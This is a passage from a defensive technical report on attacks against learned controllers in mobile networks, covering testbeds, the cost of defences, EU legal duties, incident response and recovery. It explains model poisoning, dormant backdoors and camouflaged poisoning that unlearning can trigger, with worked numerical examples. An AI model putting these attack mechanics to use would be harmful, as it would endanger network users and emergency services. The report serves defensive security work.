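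This arithmetic does not apply to attacks, because the attacker chooses the conditions. If a backdoor's trigger occurs naturally in one input in a million, 300 random trials have a 0.03% chance of including it, but an attacker who knows the trigger can present it every time. A team whose attack tests find nothing can honestly report only how many hours or episodes it searched, and with what access and knowledge.

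### Simulators, emulators, radios and live data

No single test setting can provide all the evidence. In shadow operation (the last row of the table), the controller receives live data and proposes actions, but the network does not execute them.

| Setting | What a tester can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The effect of thousands of attacks, with long recovery periods | Anything the simulated traffic and radio channels leave out |
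| Emulator running real control software | Whether message formats, permissions and timing let an attack through | How real radios and users react |
| Radio testbed | The effect of real interference and hardware delay | Effects that spread across many cells |
| Shadow operation | False alarms and proposed actions on real traffic | How the network would respond to those actions |

The jamming tests by Bogucka and colleagues show that testing with real radios is useful but has limits. They used a real base station and phone, but only one cell, and a Python program stood in for the near-real-time RIC. Even without jamming, 95% of packets took up to 40 milliseconds to make the round trip, because nobody had tuned the testbed for low delay. The improvement under jamming is therefore more informative than the delay itself, which would not justify approving a protective relay.

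They also describe an xApp that counters signalling storms, in which a device floods the network with connection requests. A cheap prepaid phone is enough to start one. The xApp identifies the device by its timing advance, a value that depends on its distance from the base station, and refuses its requests. This works for fixed sensors, the case it was designed for. But the value changes as a phone moves, and a legitimate device at the same distance shares it, so a successful test with sensors would be little evidence that the xApp works in a cell full of ambulances.

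Shadow operation suited CrossCheck, which only had to raise alarms, but it is less useful for a sleep controller. If the controller proposes sleep and the station stays awake, the test doesn't show whether the neighbour could have carried the traffic. After shadow operation, the operator can let the controller run a few cells outside any high-risk service, with the shield active, and expand its use only as the results justify. The operator should run deliberate test attacks only on isolated equipment.

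### The price of a defence

Defences use energy and reduce accuracy, and few papers measure the energy. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures it for Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence against poisoned training data. Deep Partition Aggregation assigns each training record to one of k partitions by a fixed calculation on the record's contents, trains a separate model on each partition and has the models vote. One poisoned record can therefore corrupt only one vote. If 15 models vote 11 to 4, an attacker needs poisoned records in at least four partitions to change the result.

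More partitions reduce the effect of poisoned data but leave each model less to learn from. The tests used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs with 50,000 training images, so each model had about 3,300 images with 15 partitions and 100 with 500. With 15 partitions, accuracy stayed around 80%. The attack misdirected fewer than 1% of its target images when up to 15% of the data were poisoned, and 28% when 40% were poisoned. Moving to 500 partitions raised energy use by over 200 watt-hours, or just over 10%, and lowered accuracy to about 50%.

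This is a useful example of how to weigh a defence, but it doesn't show how much energy a defence adds, because it compares two versions of the defence and includes no undefended model. The experiment also used photographs and desktop computers. At the power levels in the eight-cell study, 20 small cells would waste 200 watt-hours in under an hour by staying awake instead of in deep sleep. Training energy on that scale is a poor reason to refuse protection in a high-risk network. The delay from running 15 models for every decision could matter more. Losada and colleagues warn that many defences would struggle to meet O-RAN's time limits, though they did not test this. They also point out that a defence's pattern of power use could reveal to an attacker which defence is running.

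### Binding duties in the European Union

Of the two EU laws that matter most, only the NIS2 Directive of 2022 imposes duties that already apply to a network controller in December 2026. The directive takes effect through national laws and covers providers of public mobile networks of any size. They must manage the risks to the systems they depend on, and the required measures include incident handling, backups and supply-chain security. These duties extend to a learned controller that a provider depends on, although the directive does not single out poisoned models.

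NIS2 also requires the operator to report a significant incident in stages, with an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident can be significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption, so a poisoned model may be reportable even if the shield prevented an outage. The operator should check the details in its own country's law.

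The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a legal category much narrower than the high-risk environments described so far. The category includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. An amending law postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety legislation, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

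It is unclear whether a sleep controller is a safety component. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation, but the next paragraph of the same article still covers any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety". Describing a product as an energy saver therefore doesn't settle its classification, which also depends on what happens when it fails.

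Draft guidance from the European Commission points towards excluding network-management AI from the AI Act's high-risk category. Its examples treat AI that optimises a network or predicts its load as having no direct safety function. They also exclude a forecasting system that could affect the stability of the electricity grid, because the link to harm is indirect. Yet the same list treats a malfunctioning traffic-control system as a direct risk, partly because it could obstruct ambulances. An operator whose network controller can disconnect ambulances therefore has reason to doubt that the exclusion applies. The general part of the guidance, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), also states that it is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

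McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, adds two conditions that could determine whether a system is high-risk. The operator must be an entity that its government has designated as critical, so the same controller could be high-risk at one company and not at another. Software used purely for cybersecurity is also excluded. That would exclude an anomaly detector but perhaps not a learned shield, whose declared purpose is to prevent harm, so the shield could fall under the Act even when the controller behind it does not.

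According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline could apply to a state-run emergency network. Private operators should ask a lawyer whether retraining counts as a significant change.

For systems that do qualify, the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the robustness and cybersecurity rules. Security measures must, where appropriate, prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion. Robustness may come from backup or fail-safe plans, which would include a fallback controller. If the system keeps learning, its developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes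 how such feedback loops shift a model's data away from what it was trained on. A sleep controller can easily create such a loop, because a station that sleeps every night records no traffic at night, and the next round of training data then contains no evidence that anyone needed the station at that time.

Article 15 sets no numerical limits, and the technical standards that might supply them are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, but developers cannot yet use this route for robustness. Under the amending law, a high-risk system that meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity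 requirements, but it must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements.

### Advice and technical specifications

The most relevant government advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Agencies from seven countries published it in December 2025. Operational technology means the systems that control physical processes, such as a substation's, so the advice fits the substation's private network better than a public one. It creates no legal duties.

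CISA and its partners tell owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. It is fair to ask this of anyone proposing a learned controller for six base stations. They advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in these environments. They also warn that staff who rely on AI lose the skill to run equipment by hand, and recommend training people to check its output against other instruments. For a network operator, that means practising checks against the core network's records before an incident requires them.

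Technical specifications bind an operator only where a contract, licence or national rule makes them compulsory. 3GPP's 5G security specification, TS 33.501, most directly addresses who may join federated training. From Release 18, it covers how NWDAFs, the core network's analytics functions, are authorised to join a training group. This keeps out unauthorised functions but doesn't stop authorised ones that act maliciously. The provisions also apply to functions in the core, so an operator that trains across base stations has to write its own admission rules.

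ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI systems as EN 304 223. They cover a system from design to disposal and make a good checklist for a purchase contract. The O-RAN Alliance maintains a threat assessment for its whole architecture and a separate study of machine-learning security. Losada and colleagues consider the Alliance's catalogue of vulnerabilities a great effort but describe the available solutions as incomplete. If a vendor states that its xApp "complies with O-RAN security", the operator should therefore ask which requirements it meets and who tested them.

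### The first hours of an incident

Suppose the core network's records show 30 phones at a station whose own counter shows three. Someone has to decide quickly whether this is a fault or an attack, but in either case the operator first wakes the affected cells and hands them to the fallback controller. That controller must not take its measurements from the suspect station.

At the same time, the operator contains the damage. The training server stops accepting updates and sending out new models, so a poisoned model spreads no further. Engineers revoke the station's signing key, or the suspect xApp's permission to write data and send commands. They should avoid switching the station off if people still depend on it. A restart could also erase any traces the intruder left in memory.

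Detection, containment and the change of controller may overlap within a few minutes, even though a written plan lists them in that order. If callers are losing service, operators cannot wait for a diagnosis before restoring it.

The next step is to preserve the evidence, before anyone reinstalls software. Investigators will need the raw telemetry, the shield's log of proposed and permitted actions, every version of the model, and each station's updates with the round in which it sent them. The updates take little storage if the controller is small. With about 3,300 parameters of four bytes each, an update takes 13 kilobytes, so 20 cells that train every 15 minutes produce about 25 megabytes a day, or 9 gigabytes a year. The archive needs strong protection because updates can reveal traffic records, and it should be stored where no participant or RIC can alter it.

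Secure aggregation rules out such an archive because the server can access only totals. An operator that chooses secure aggregation for privacy therefore cannot determine later which station sent what.

### Why an old copy may already be poisoned

Restoring last week's model may not undo an attack, because attacks usually start before anyone notices them. Suppose an engineer opens a station's cabinet on 20 March, for the first time since an inspection on 2 October, and finds an unknown laptop wired to the equipment. Unless other evidence gives a later date, the intruder could have had access since 3 October. If the operator keeps weekly copies of the model for 12 weeks, the oldest dates from late December, so every copy could have been made after the attack began.

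An accurate copy of the model may still contain a dormant backdoor, so the operator should keep a copy from every full inspection of the sites, however old it gets. Testing all these copies on the list of dangerous states may show when the model's behaviour changed, which helps to date the attack. A backdoor planted by the supplier is worse because it may be present in every copy, including the first.

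An old policy may also no longer suit the network if streets, masts or traffic have changed. It should go through the same acceptance checks as a newly bought one, while the fallback stays in control.

The attacker may also have corrupted more than the model file. A controller that learns from stored experience will relearn the attack if false rewards remain in the store. Each honest station has a local model that trained on the poisoned shared model. Engineers may have counted the attacker's telemetry as normal traffic when they last calibrated the anomaly detector. They have to restore the model file, stored experience, local models and detector calibration to the same date, or the restored policy will drift towards the poisoned one again.

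### Removing one participant's influence

Going back to the October model discards nearly six months of learning from honest stations. Federated unlearning is meant to remove one participant's contribution while keeping the rest. The cleanest method is to return to the model from before the participant could have been compromised and retrain without that participant. Faster methods use the stored updates to approximate the result.

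Deleting the attacker's stored updates is not enough to repair the model. Suppose a parameter starts at 0, and in each round nine honest stations each send an update that would move it four fifths of the way to a target of 1. In the first round, each sends 0.8. The attacker, a tenth station, sends −7.2, which cancels the others, so the parameter stays at 0. The same happens in the second round. If the server then drops the attacker's updates and averages the other nine in each round, the parameter becomes 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, well above the target. Without the attacker, it would have reached 0.8 after one round and 0.96 after two. The honest stations computed their second-round updates from the poisoned model, so those updates are wrong for a clean one.

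Reinforcement learning records have the same problem. If a captured station kept its cells asleep, its neighbours recorded real congestion and low rewards, and retraining on those records would teach the controller about conditions the attacker created. Investigators may therefore have to exclude the neighbours' records from that period as well as everything the captured station contributed.

Unlearning can even trigger an attack. *Towards Robust and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Gao, 2025) describes camouflaged poisoning, in which harmful data and harmless-looking data offset each other during training. Suppose one set of records pushes a parameter down by 0.5 and another pushes it up by 0.5. The model looks normal until the operator removes the second set, perhaps to meet a routine privacy request, which leaves the parameter 0.5 too low. Gao's tests used benchmark images, so the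 danger to a network controller is unmeasured, but the mechanism does not depend on images. The operator should remove everything a suspect participant contributed, never just the records the participant chose, and test the result as a new model.

Gao also proposes a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses between no unlearning, partial unlearning and full removal based on each participant's contribution, the privacy at stake and the computation required. That could suit a service with millions of phones and constant deletion requests. After an attack on a high-risk network, however, the operator would be relying on a second learned policy to repair the first. A sleep controller with a few thousand parameters is small enough to retrain instead, if the operator has kept clean records to retrain it on.

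Every form of unlearning requires someone to identify the compromised participant first. Unlearning cannot retrieve leaked customer data, recall copies of the model that the intruder took, or undo the effects of the night when the cells were in sleep mode. If the captured station was the one beside the stadium, removing its influence also removes what the model had learned about crowds. The operator can keep that station on the fallback until it has collected new records.

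### Letting a station back in

A captured station should resume carrying calls under the fallback before it resumes contributing to the shared model, because carrying calls requires trustworthy radio software, while training also requires trustworthy counters and records. Engineers should inspect the hardware, reinstall the software from a signed copy, issue new keys and compare the counters with the core network's figures over several busy and quiet periods.

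The server can then check the station's updates for a while without including them in the average. If they look reasonable for that kind of site and improve the model on verified records, the server can start including them under a tight clipping limit. An attacker could pass this trial by sending normal updates until it ends, so the physical inspection matters more than the trial results.

The operator also has to find out how the intruder got in before readmitting the station. If the intruder used a stolen key, the operator revokes and replaces it. If the intruder exploited a flaw in software that all eight stations run, the other seven may also be compromised, and restoring the shared model before patching them would let the attacker start again. The operator then adds the attack to the tests that every later version of the controller has to pass.
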